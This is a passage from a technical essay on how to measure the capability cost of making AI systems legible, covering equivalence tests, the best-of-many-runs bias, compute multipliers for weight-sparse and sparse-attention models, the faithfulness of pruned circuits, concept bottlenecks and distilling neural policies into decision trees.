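| Estimated loss | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Any loss is negligible |
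| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes | There is a loss, but it is negligible |
| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Yes | No | There is a substantial loss |
| 1.0 | −2.5 to 4.5 | No | No | The study can't tell |

A paper that reports only significance would describe the first and last rows in the same words. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) avoids this by labelling inconclusive results "no difference detected" and never treating them as equivalence.

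The lower limit is usually unnecessary for legibility, because nobody would object if the legible system performed better. Researchers can instead use a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether the loss is smaller than the margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model has some other advantage, such as being easier to interpret.

The margin should reflect what users would tolerate. Pan and colleagues surveyed 154 people, mostly students, who chose between a readable rule and a more accurate black box. About 80% accepted a relative accuracy loss of up to 4%, or about 2.3 points at 57% accuracy. At a 5% loss, roughly another fifth of them switched to the black box. At a 25% loss, at least 30% still preferred the rule. A margin of 2 points would therefore suit most of these people, though doctors or judges might choose differently.

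Establishing equivalence within a small margin takes a lot of data. At 57% accuracy and with no true difference, an unpaired study needs about 10,500 problems for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. If both systems answer the same problems, and exactly one system is right on 10% of them, about 2,100 problems are enough.

A wide margin makes equivalence easier to establish but less informative. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests whether changing a model's apparent preferences affects its accuracy, with an equivalence margin of 5 points. The researchers had set the same figure as the smallest effect that would support an explanation based on preferences, so they acknowledge that equivalence within the margin doesn't exclude such an effect. They had 5,000 problems for each condition but couldn't match individual problems from the results they had recorded, so the test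 compared averages from just three runs.

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can pick one that passes, which is another problem and one that *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) examines. If the interval for a loss runs from −1 to 2.8 points, a researcher can pick a margin of 3 and claim equivalence, although a margin of 2 would have failed. One alternative is to report the smallest margin that would have passed, here 2.8, and let readers decide whether it is small enough, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests that remain valid when the margin depends on the data.

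### Costs on hard problems

An equivalence test can succeed just because the problems are too easy. If the legible system scores 97%, the measured gap can't be larger than 3 points, even if the unconstrained system would do much better on harder problems.

Suppose that 95% of a benchmark's problems are easy and both systems solve 99% of them. The unconstrained system solves 40% of the hard problems, and the legible one solves 20%. Their overall scores are 96.05% and 95.05%, a gap of 1 point. On 1,024 problems, a paired comparison would give a 90% interval for the gap with an upper end of about 1.9 points, even if the two systems failed independently on the easy problems. The study could correctly report equivalence within 2 points, even though the legible system solves only half as many hard problems.

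Reporting the hard problems separately reveals the difference. There are only about 51 of them, but if the unconstrained system solves every hard problem that the legible one does, the 95% interval for the loss is roughly 9 to 31 points. Krishnamachari gives the same advice for computer systems in general, comparing two job schedulers. The better one cuts the average delay by 63% when the load is light and 92% when it is heavy, and a single average would hide where it helps most.

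Researchers need to decide which problems are hard without looking at the results of the systems they are comparing. If they call a problem hard whenever the legible system fails on it, that system will score zero on the hard problems, and the constraint will seem to reduce capability a lot. They could instead judge difficulty by the number of steps in a reference solution or by a third model's success rate. Extremely hard problems are no more useful than easy ones for this comparison, because two systems that both score 1% also show almost no gap.

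The measure of legibility can also be too easy. Gao and colleagues used 20 simple coding tasks, and they chose which circuits to interpret by hand partly because those circuits looked simple. Their frontier therefore shows how legible a network's simplest behaviours are at each level of capability. For complicated behaviours, the same degree of legibility could require giving up much more capability.

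### The best of many runs

A frontier keeps only the best run at each level of legibility, and the best score is often partly due to luck. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and measurement adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 72.3% on average, and with 100 models it will be about 73.8%. The frontier rises as the team trains more models, even if none of them is better than the first.

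This bias can make a cost appear when there is none. In the invented example, the best system overall is chosen from six runs, but the best system with a legibility of at least 0.85 is chosen from only three. If all six had the same true accuracy and the same measurement error of 1.5 points, the best of the six would still score about 0.6 points higher on average than the best of the three. The bias can also favour a method that has had more trials than the other.

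Errors in measuring legibility matter too, because a run can pass the threshold by luck. If the threshold is 0.85 and readers judge 200 solutions from a model with a true legibility of 0.83, the model will pass about a quarter of the time. The team might then place an accurate model on the frontier at a level of legibility it doesn't have.

Even the order of the points may be unreliable. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine language models on a general-knowledge test and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends paired comparisons to whole sets of models, including the runs of a hyperparameter sweep. A frontier built from six runs involves 15 pairwise comparisons,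 so it needs a similar correction before anyone concludes that one run dominates another.

The usual remedy is to choose the frontier runs on one set of problems and measure them again on another, where lucky runs tend to fall back towards their true accuracy. Pan and colleagues didn't do this for the two rival rule-list methods. They chose those methods' settings by accuracy on the test data, but tuned their own method on the training data. This probably inflates the rivals' accuracy, so in this respect the comparison put their own method at a disadvantage.

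Testing on fresh problems corrects for a score that was high by chance, but it doesn't show whether the training run itself was lucky. If one random starting point produces an unusually good model, that model will do well on new problems too, and it belongs on the frontier because developers could use it. To find out what a method usually achieves, researchers have to repeat the training from several starting points and report the average result as well as the best.

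## What does it take to give both systems the same compute?

Measuring the capability cost requires giving both systems the same resources, which researchers usually measure in compute. But a network's size, the number of calculations it performs and the time they take can change independently, so a comparison that holds one equal usually leaves the others unequal.

### Parameters, operations and time

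A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are weights. For example, an ordinary network might have 10 million weights, while a much wider network might have 1 billion, with 99% of them forced to zero by training. Both have 10 million non-zero weights, so a researcher could call them the same size.

The ordinary network needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to process a token. Learning from the token takes about four more, two to carry the error signal back through the network and two to calculate how the weight should change. Software that skips zeros can avoid much of this work in the wide network. But Gao and colleagues point out that their method still has to calculate a change for every weight, including the zeros, because it uses those changes to decide which weights to keep.

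| Quantity | Ordinary network | Sparse network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-zero weights | 10 million | 10 million | 1 |
| All weights | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 |
| Training operations per token, zeros included | 60 million | 6 billion | 100 |
| Training operations per token, zeros skipped where possible | 60 million | 2.04 billion | 34 |
| Inference operations per token, zeros skipped | 20 million | 20 million | 1 |
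| Inference time per token at peak speed, zeros skipped | 1 unit | 16 units | 16 |

The last two rows differ because the chips that run neural networks have special circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those circuits can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros became faster once fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

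Another drawback of matching time is that it partly measures engineering. Programmers have spent years speeding up ordinary networks, whereas Gao and colleagues chose not to rebuild their code for speed so that they could change it quickly. Better software would close some of the gap but probably not all of it. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place.

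The best quantity to match depends on who is paying for the compute. A company that serves millions of users cares most about inference compute, while a laboratory that trains one legible model to study it cares mainly about training compute. Buyers rarely pay by the number of non-zero weights, so matching that number alone does little to ensure equal budgets.

### The compute multiplier

The next choice is how to express the gap. A language model's loss is the average penalty it receives for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. As developers add compute $C$, the loss tends to follow a scaling law:

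$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$E$ is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls. Suppose a legible system's reducible loss is $1+\delta$ times the unconstrained system's on the same compute, and the same exponent applies to both. The compute multiplier, meaning how many times more compute the legible system needs to catch up, is then

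$$M=(1+\delta)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, a 2% gap in reducible loss corresponds to a compute difference of about 1.5 times, and a 10% gap to about 6.7 times. A paper could accurately report the 10% gap as a 10% higher loss or as an 85% waste of compute, and most readers would interpret the two descriptions very differently.

The multiplier also depends on the curve used to calculate it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted an exponent of about 0.05 to the whole loss, without subtracting a floor. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) subtracted a floor, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15. With that exponent, a 10% gap in reducible loss corresponds to only 1.9 times the compute. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report the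 gap in loss and the curve they used to convert it.

OpenAI researchers used this kind of conversion in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the original activity, but the rewriting loses information. When GPT-4 ran on activity rewritten with a dictionary of 16 million features, its loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

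Other researchers had often reported the share of loss "recovered", where 0% is the loss with the activity deleted and 100% is the normal loss. This can make a large gap look tiny. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activity deleted and 2.2 with the activity rewritten by the autoencoder. The autoencoder has recovered 98% of the loss, but the loss is still 10% higher than normal. If the whole loss falls with compute with an exponent of 0.05, a model trained with 6.7 times less compute would have the same loss.

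Developers can avoid that loss of capability by running the original model for users and using the autoencoder only for study. The 10% figure then measures how much the researchers' picture of the model leaves out.

### How the weight-sparse models work

Weight-sparse models need a lot of compute because of how Gao and colleagues impose the constraint. After every training step, their code keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer over the first half of training. The code also zeroes about three-quarters of the activations, the values the network's units produce for a given text.

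A pruning algorithm finds the circuit for a task, such as deciding how many brackets should close a list, by attaching a switch to every node in the network. It trains the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node that is off outputs its average value regardless of the input text. The circuit consists of the nodes that stay on and the connections between them.

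The team tuned the pruning separately for each pair of model and task, using 256 trial runs each time. With 20 tasks, measuring the legibility of one model takes about 5,000 runs. The team did the same for ordinary models, which makes it less likely that the sparse models' circuits look small only because the team searched harder for them.

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size comes from comparing models of similar capability, and the team estimates that the models with smaller circuits need 100 to 1,000 times the compute to reach that capability. If reducible loss scales with compute with an exponent of 0.05, their reducible loss would be 26% to 41% higher on equal compute. These percentages are rough because nobody fitted that exponent to the team's Python data.

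The compute budget also affects how to interpret the team's finding that wider networks have a better frontier. The team held the number of non-zero weights fixed as they widened the networks, but doubling the width roughly quadruples the total number of weights. If the software processes the zeros, the training operations per token also roughly quadruple, so each width gives a frontier for a different budget. A developer with a fixed budget would then have to save compute elsewhere to reach the better frontier of a wider network.

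Spending the extra compute on more training data improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so the frontier stayed about where it was.

Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the multiplier, which is partly due to inefficiencies such as the many neurons that go dead during training and waste compute. But they consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. A post about the work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says the clean circuits come at "a terrible cost" in training. It describes having to train a new model as a downside the researchers accepted.

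One way around this is to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. In the sparse model, they found a node that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. When they changed that node and used the bridges to carry the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

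If bridges worked on large models, users could keep the ordinary model's full capability, and the sparse model would use compute only for research. However, the ordinary model itself would be no more legible than before, and people would understand it only as far as the sparse model matched it.

### Do the circuits describe the model?

A small circuit is evidence of a legible network only if the network uses it. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this with weight-sparse models he trained on simple stories. He largely reproduced the main result. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model at the same task loss. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

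He then gave the pruning algorithm the nonsense task of predicting "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name. There was no reason for the network to contain a mechanism for this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The algorithm can apparently build a working mechanism out of parts that the network uses for something else.

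Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full network on new prompts. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to continue it with the pronoun for the first person named. Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full network was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must usually have matched the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender sentences.

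One possible cause is that the network rescales its activity before it produces an output. Deleting most of the nodes shrinks the activity, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, and a weak signal from a few nodes can appear sufficient to produce the output. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, much larger circuits were needed to reach the same loss.

Some of this may not apply to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, though a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. He blames the pruning algorithm and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training.

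Gao and colleagues have evidence that at least some of their circuits are real. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed. They also used their bracket-counting circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit judges how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute the average, so they expected the unpruned network to close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar capability. A successful prediction about the unpruned network is much stronger evidence than a low loss from a pruned one, but this prediction concerns only one of the 20 tasks.

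They also acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activity with activity from other inputs instead of an average. The problem is common. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient for a behaviour all at once.

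Better pruning would probably make the circuits larger in both sparse and ordinary networks, so the 16-fold difference could shrink or grow. Drori lists remeasuring it with a more faithful method as a next step. A commenter on his post suggests deleting randomly or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, which would make it harder for the effects of the deletions to cancel out.

In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by testing weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed. They then asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". A rule passed only if restoring the weight where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it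 everywhere else undid no more than 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text that the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Non-zero weights that reliably pass |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's weight-sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero and need no explanation. If the tested weights are typical, unexplained weights make up about 1.8% of all weights in the sparse model and 98.5% in the ordinary one. However, the models are matched on total number of weights, not capability. An ordinary model only as capable as the sparse one could be much smaller, and a larger share of its weights might pass the test.

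The results support the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret, and they don't rely on the algorithm that Drori criticised. But 85% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model did not reliably pass, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what that weight contributes.

### Sparse attention with almost no loss

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, report a far smaller cost. They constrain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, by limiting which tokens can read from which others. Their method starts from an ordinary trained model and adds a gate to every possible link between two tokens. Further training closes as many gates as possible:

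$$\min\ \text{expected number of open links}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{loss}\le\tau.$$

The code automatically increases the pressure to close gates while the loss is below the target $\tau$ and reduces it when the loss rises above $\tau$. The researchers therefore choose the loss in advance and measure how sparse the attention can be at that loss.

GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its links open, and OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with 0.44%. On four tasks, the circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads, the units that read information from other tokens, and 5 to 97 times fewer links.

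According to the paper's abstract, the models keep their original pretraining loss, but their target losses were slightly higher, at 3.50 rather than 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 rather than 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo's increase is only 1.8%, but on Kaplan and colleagues' curve it corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 times in compute, so the sparse model performs like one trained with about 70% of the original budget. Hoffmann and colleagues' curve gives about 1.6 times. Neither team fitted its curve to OLMo, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a difference small enough to round away in a summary could still matter to a developer.

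In the main experiments, the researchers also gave extra training only to the sparse models, 7 days on one H100 for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo. GPT-2 might have improved during that week even without the gates, particularly because the researchers trained and tested it on the same collection of web text, in passages of just 64 tokens. The fair baseline would be an ordinary copy with the same extra training. Comparing the sparse model with the untouched original may make the loss in capability look smaller than it is.

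Draye and colleagues included that baseline in a smaller experiment. They trained ordinary and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 5 billion tokens, then ran two tests of how well each version retrieved facts from long texts. The ordinary version scored 91.8% and 92.5%, and the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%. This is better evidence that the loss is small, though the researchers call it preliminary and retrieval is only one kind of ability.

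Closing more than 99% of the links doesn't save any inference compute either. The software has to calculate the gate for each pair of tokens to determine which links to close, and it runs slightly slower than the standard software for ordinary attention.

These results don't contradict the much larger penalty for weight-sparse models, because Draye and colleagues impose a much weaker constraint. Their method makes it easier to see where information moves but leaves the layers that process it as dense as before. A person can follow which words influenced a prediction without knowing what the network calculated from them.

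Counting links also favours a sparse model automatically. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) examined this in image-recognition networks by removing weights after training. Pruned networks usually need further training to recover their accuracy, so the researchers gave an unpruned network the same further training. The pruned networks' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because the networks themselves did. The circuits used at least as large a share of the remaining weights as before.

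The sparse-attention models show a similar pattern. Their total open links fell by a factor of more than 200, while their circuits shrank by a factor of at most 97, so each circuit uses a larger share of the remaining links. For a person tracing a prediction by hand, the number of links matters more than the share, so having fewer links is an improvement. However, the smaller number is weaker evidence that the model has learned a simpler method.

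The baseline can also look less legible than it is if researchers interpret it with a poor tool. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. Better tools for interpreting ordinary models would reduce the legibility advantage used to justify a legible architecture's extra compute.

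### Does the multiplier hold at larger scale?

Legible models are mostly small, so developers who want to know what a large one would cost have to extrapolate. A constant multiplier requires both kinds of system to improve at the same rate. Let the unconstrained system's reducible loss fall with exponent $\alpha$ and the legible system's with exponent $\beta$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$M(C)=k\,C^{\alpha/\beta-1},$$

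where $C$ is the unconstrained system's compute and $k$ is a constant. If $\alpha=\beta$, the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the legible system improves more slowly, the multiplier grows.

Small differences in the exponents have large effects on the multiplier. Suppose the multiplier is 100 for a small model and $\alpha$ is 0.05. After a million-fold increase in compute, the multiplier would be about 460 if $\beta$ is 0.045 and about 28 if $\beta$ is 0.055. These cases would be hard to tell apart with small models. Across a 100-fold range of compute, an exponent of 0.045 instead of 0.05 changes the ratio between the two losses by only 2.3%, and differences in tuning could easily hide that.

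Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied efficiency gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network. Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased, so their advantage grew with scale. For many other innovations, they found little difference in the rate of improvement. A multiplier measured on small models may therefore be reliable for some changes to a network and badly wrong for others, and only experiments at several scales can show whether it is reliable for a legibility constraint.

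Wider sparse networks offer a better tradeoff between capability and interpretability, which is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues have not kept the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also warn that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, no amount of compute would produce a capable model that meets the threshold, and the multiplier would be infinite.

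The researchers hope to build sparse, interpretable models as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train. If sparse models still needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute at that size, matching GPT-3 would take between $3\times10^{25}$ and $3\times10^{26}$ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2\times10^{25}$ operations, which is below even the low end of that range.

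## What if one system has more data or a better starting point?

Two systems can use the same compute and nominally the same training set but still learn from very different information. For example, a hospital might train both on the same X-rays but give only the legible system doctors' descriptions of each image. Five kinds of extra information can give one system an advantage.

| Extra information | Example | Matched baseline |
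|---|---|---|
| Human annotation | Doctors note bone spurs as well as the diagnosis | An unconstrained system that also learns from the notes |
| Hand-built features | A programmer extracts the ball's position from a video game's screen | An unconstrained system that can also use the position |
| Synthetic examples | A simulator generates rare cases | An unconstrained system that trains on the same cases |
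| Pretraining on human-written text | A language model can already write readable solutions | An unconstrained system with an equally helpful start |
| Labels from a stronger model | A neural network supplies the right action for a decision tree to copy | An unconstrained system that learns from the same labels |

Pretraining is the hardest of these to match. Kirchner and colleagues started both sides from the same model, but a model trained on human-written derivations may already write in a style close to legible. A capability cost measured from that starting point applies only to developers who have such a model.

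### Extra labels and features

A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether an image shows named concepts, such as a bone spur, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A person can inspect and correct the concepts. But someone has to label the concepts for training, and Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real data sets include such labels.

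*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks on knee X-rays and bird photographs. On the X-rays, one version needed about 25% of the data to match an ordinary network trained on all of it. On the birds, that version was less accurate than the ordinary network at every amount of data. The ordinary networks had no concept labels, so these results combine the effects of the bottleneck and the extra labels.

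Researchers can separate the two effects by giving the labels to an unconstrained system as well. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes hybrids that learn the concepts but can also use other information from the image. On artificial images, the hybrids were generally the most accurate models, and they did no worse than an ordinary network even when the concepts were useless. A hybrid is therefore a fairer baseline for a bottleneck model than an ordinary network is, and often a more accurate one.

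The baseline should be free to ignore the extra information. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) gives legible agents and neural baselines the same descriptions of the objects in two Atari games, and notes that this may change performance compared with training on images. If a network scores higher when trained on images, that score should be the baseline.

Hand-built features can matter more than the choice of model. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained decision trees to copy a neural network that fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal on a grid. Trees that used relations between the agent and the objects scored 0.968, about the same as the network's 0.966. Trees built by the same algorithm from grid coordinates scored 0.612, and zero on grids of other sizes. They had a median of 359 leaves, compared with 17 for the trees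 that used relations.

Features can also make a legible system appear to beat an unconstrained one. On a similar task, Garrido-Merchán deliberately cut a network's training short, turned its behaviour into a logic program, then edited the program to improve it. The edited program outscored the network by about 0.10 and reached the best possible score in 14 of 15 runs. But it included a hand-written search for the shortest path, and the editing procedure used a complete model of the task's 16,944 possible states. A developer could have used that model to calculate an optimal policy directly, with no legibility constraint. That policy could not have scored higher in those 14 runs, so the capability cost there was zero, and the apparent gain came from the weak baseline.

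### Copying a trained network

Decision trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning, so researchers often train a neural network first and then teach a tree to copy its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. This method is called distillation. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced an influential version called VIPER.

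VIPER first records which states the network visits and which action it takes in each, then fits a tree to the record. The tree's mistakes lead it to states that the network never visited, which the record doesn't cover. VIPER therefore runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the actions the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It repeats this many times (80 in the video game Pong) and keeps the best tree.

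The network also supplies an estimate of how much each decision matters. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the future reward it predicts after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ the reward it predicts after its own preferred action. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the most that a single wrong action could lose. In Pong, this is small when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. With this weighting, a tree with 769 nodes achieved the perfect score of 21. Without it, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. The tree also had the advantage of hand-built features, because it used seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, while the network played from images.

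Later results vary greatly. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten tasks. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, compared smaller distilled trees with trees they trained directly. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

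| Task | Study | Leaves in the tree | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Lunar lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 233 | 149 |
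| Lunar lander | Marton and colleagues | up to 256 | −150 | 241 |

On the running robot, the 2018 tree scored 4% below its teacher and the 2026 tree scored 44% below its own, but the 2026 tree still had the higher score. Its gap looks worse mainly because its teacher was more than twice as good. The size of the gap is therefore not very informative unless the teacher is close to the best network possible within the budget.

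The same problem explains why the tree beat its teacher network at lunar lander. The teacher scored 149, below the 200 usually required to count the task as solved. Ringer and Tokic suspect that it had overfitted. Marton and colleagues' network scored 241. The tree scored 233, which is 84 points more than its teacher but 8 points less than Marton and colleagues' network.

Most of these trees are also too large for a person to read. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, so size mattered less to them. Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for another version of lunar lander from 1,024 leaves to 32. Its score fell from 237 to 206, while the network scored 262.

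In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 student policies from ready-made teacher networks. The students almost always matched their teachers on simple control tasks, but on average they did not match them on simulated robots or Atari games. None solved the Atari game Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state. Some students were very small neural networks that learned from the same teachers as the trees, so the two can be compared with matched labels. The small networks did better on the simple tasks, but the trees did better on the Atari games.

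### Never building the teacher

Distillation measures the capability cost of deploying a legible system when a developer is allowed to build an illegible one first. It does not measure the cost of never building the illegible system. Every legible system that a developer can build without a teacher is still available when teachers are allowed, so at the same threshold and budget

$$\text{cost}_{\text{no teacher}}(t,B)\;\ge\;\text{cost}_{\text{teacher allowed}}(t,B)\;\ge\;0.$$

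The difference can be large because a simple policy may exist but be hard to find. In cart-pole, a controller has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to copy a finished network, and the tree got a perfect score of 200 with a single yes-or-no question. An older method that trains a tree without a network to copy reached only 104.3 after 200,000 attempts. But Marton and colleagues' newer direct method got a perfect score on its version of cart-pole, so the older method's low score isn't evidence that a good tree needs a network to copy.

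On lunar lander, Marton and colleagues' directly trained trees scored −57, which was better than their distilled trees but 298 points below the network. All three methods used a million training steps. The directly trained trees averaged only about 50 nodes across the tasks, so their size may explain part of the gap. Their training also used a neural network to estimate future rewards. The final policy didn't need that network, but even this experiment doesn't show what developers could achieve without any illegible system.

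The purpose of the constraint determines which cost is relevant. A company that needs a robot controller it can verify may accept an illegible teacher that stays in the laboratory. If the purpose is to avoid building powerful systems that nobody understands, distillation fails it because the illegible teacher has already been built. The same question arises outside reinforcement learning. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for images and text in which a black-box teacher guides the choice of concepts for a bottleneck model.

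When a legible system is distilled from a teacher network, its training budget should include the teacher's training unless the teacher already exists for another purpose. Bastani and colleagues counted the teacher's training attempts in their cart-pole comparison. Researchers who download a finished network and count only the distillation may leave out most of the training.

A distilled tree may also perform worse than the best tree of its size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance. So if the network is the best available, the performance gap between it and a distilled tree is only an upper limit on the capability cost when a teacher is allowed.

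### Repairing the data

The comparisons so far fix the data in advance. Rudin thinks this is the wrong test, because in practice people look at a model's results, find problems in the data, fix them and train again. Rudin and colleagues argue that a readable model makes this easier, which often leads to better accuracy.

Her main example is the New York power-grid project, whose data included free-text repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1890s. By interpreting the results, the team found errors and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models at the end were sparse and used features the team had developed during the project.

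In a smaller example, Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a grid containing lava, with the goal always in the top right corner. They could see from reading the tree that the agent had learned to follow a wall and avoid lava, but not to look for the goal. When they retrained it with the goal and lava in random places, the new tree succeeded on those grids too. Illegible policies had the same fault, but the researchers would have needed other tools or well-chosen tests to find it.

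The obvious reply is that the unconstrained system should get the repaired data as well. Nothing prevents a developer from training a network on the randomised grids. Suppose a readable model helps a team find a set of wrong labels, with these invented accuracies:

| Training data | Unconstrained system | Legible system |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 79% |
| Repaired | 87% | 85% |

With the original data, the legible system is 1 point worse. If only its builders find and fix the errors, it is 5 points better, and this is the comparison that supports Rudin. If both systems use the repaired data, the legible one is 2 points worse. An unconstrained developer could build a legible model to find the errors, then deploy a network trained on the repaired data. This is distillation in reverse, since a legible system helps build an illegible one, and the budget should include the resources used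 to build the legible model.

The reply doesn't fully answer Rudin, because a readable model reveals only the faults that affect it. A network trained on medical images might rely on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, which a model using age and blood pressure would never reveal. The data can also change after deployment, and Rudin and colleagues argue that problems are then much harder to diagnose in a black box, though they acknowledge that it may be possible to find faults without understanding the model. It is unclear how much harder diagnosis is with a black box, because the New York project had no second team doing the same work with black boxes.

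Some practical advantages of legible models come from using fewer inputs rather than from being readable. Rudin notes that typing errors are common when people fill in the survey for COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of surveys with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of surveys with three entries. A neural network with three inputs would have the same advantage.

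### Stating the data cost as a multiplier

A learning curve shows how performance changes with the number of training examples. If the legible system needs $m_L(p)$ examples to reach performance $p$ and the unconstrained system needs $m_U(p)$, the data multiplier is

$$M_D(p)=\frac{m_L(p)}{m_U(p)}.$$

A value above 1 means that the legible system needs more data. Here is an invented pair of learning curves:

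| Training examples | Unconstrained system | Legible system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 74% | 77% |
| 4,000 | 78% | 78% |
| 8,000 | 82% | 79% |

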